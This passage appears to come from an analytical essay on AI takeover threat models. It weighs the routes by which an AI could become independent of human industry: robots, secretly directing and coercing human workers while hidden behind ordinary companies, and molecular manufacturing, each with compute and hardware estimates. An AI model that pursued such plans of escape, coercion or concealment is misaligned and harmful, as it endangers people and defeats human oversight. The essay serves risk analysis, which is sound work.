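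Cotra thinks poor control limits robots more than poor bodies do, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. She puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within ten years at more than half and thinks five years is possible. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 percent, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

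Lee's evidence comes from self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread much more slowly than their early performance suggested. That is a good reason to be cautious about predicted dates, but the companies building those machines had to make a profit and satisfy regulators. An AI that already controlled a government or a large industry could ignore profit and regulators, and could use robots that broke down every week as long as other robots could repair them. Lee's longer estimate therefore seems more convincing for an AI that waits for the market to automate everything than for one that could direct the work itself.

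### Keeping people at work

An AI could also leave people in their jobs and direct them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. The workers would need little expertise, because the AI would supply it. Lee agrees that this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks the arrangement would take tens of millions of workers, and he rejects Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest.

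This route needs no new industry, so it could come first. The AI would have to keep enough people working, through pay, deception or force, and stop them from organising against it. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, using a separate copy of a human-level AI to watch each of 30 million workers would take 30 million H100e, more than half of the world's stock in late 2026. If each copy could watch 50 workers, 600,000 H100e would be enough.

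The technical requirements are the least disputed part of this route. The main dispute is whether people would obey an AI that openly ruled them. A hidden AI that worked through ordinary companies and paid ordinary wages would avoid that question while it stayed hidden.

Some people argue that an AI would keep humans permanently, because no machine it could build would make better use of the same material. Byrnes mentions this argument but doesn't believe it. Even if it were true of the first few decades, it would give people little security, since each improvement in robots would reduce the number of workers the AI needed.

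### Molecular manufacturing

The quickest way for an AI to become independent of human industry would be to use very small machines that copy themselves from common materials, an idea usually called nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. Cotra imagines microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that could replicate within hours using elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI that had them might not need mines, robot factories or today's chip industry.

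Bacteria show that machines of this general kind are physically possible, but not that anyone could design one that makes computers, or how many experiments the design would take. The AI would also need a laboratory, staffed by humans or capable robots, to make the first machines. The machines would have to supply enough computing power to replace the chips, though they could be useful without being more energy-efficient than a brain.

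This is the most disputed route. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability for it, because a superintelligence might discover new technology quickly. Lee expects that sufficiently intelligent AIs would eventually find something that works, but thinks it could take decades. More computing power would speed up the design work but could not make a culture grow faster or show in advance which experiments would fail. Nobody can usefully estimate the hardware or time this route would need without evidence about how many experiments are necessary.

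### The date of a takeover and the hardware it needs

If an AI must be independent of human industry before it can take control, a takeover has to wait for robots or some new technology. On Denain and Rivière's figures, that means waiting at least several years after robots become generally useful, and in that time people could notice the danger and limit how many robots AIs control. If the AI can keep people working without their consent, it could take control sooner, but it would still have to wait for robots or new technology before killing everyone.

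An AI that can wait, and that expects to control the world's chips eventually, also has a strong reason not to damage the industry that makes them. If an attack in late 2026 ended production and 9 percent of chips failed each year, a stock of 50 million H100e would shrink to about 34 million by late 2030. If production continued, the world might have 350 million by then, about ten times as many. But waiting would also give defenders several more years of growth in their own hardware.

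To do without human industry, an AI would need a minimum amount of computing power, whatever share of the world's total that was. Seven million robots that needed 10^15 FLOP/s each would take 7 million H100e, about as much as OpenAI probably has now, and the AIs that planned and managed the work would need additional computing power. If each robot needed 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's figure, 700,000 H100e would be enough for the robots. If each robot needed 10,000 chips, the total would be 70 billion, or 200 times the stock projected for 2030, and an AI would have to keep using human workers until it found a much more efficient way to control machines.
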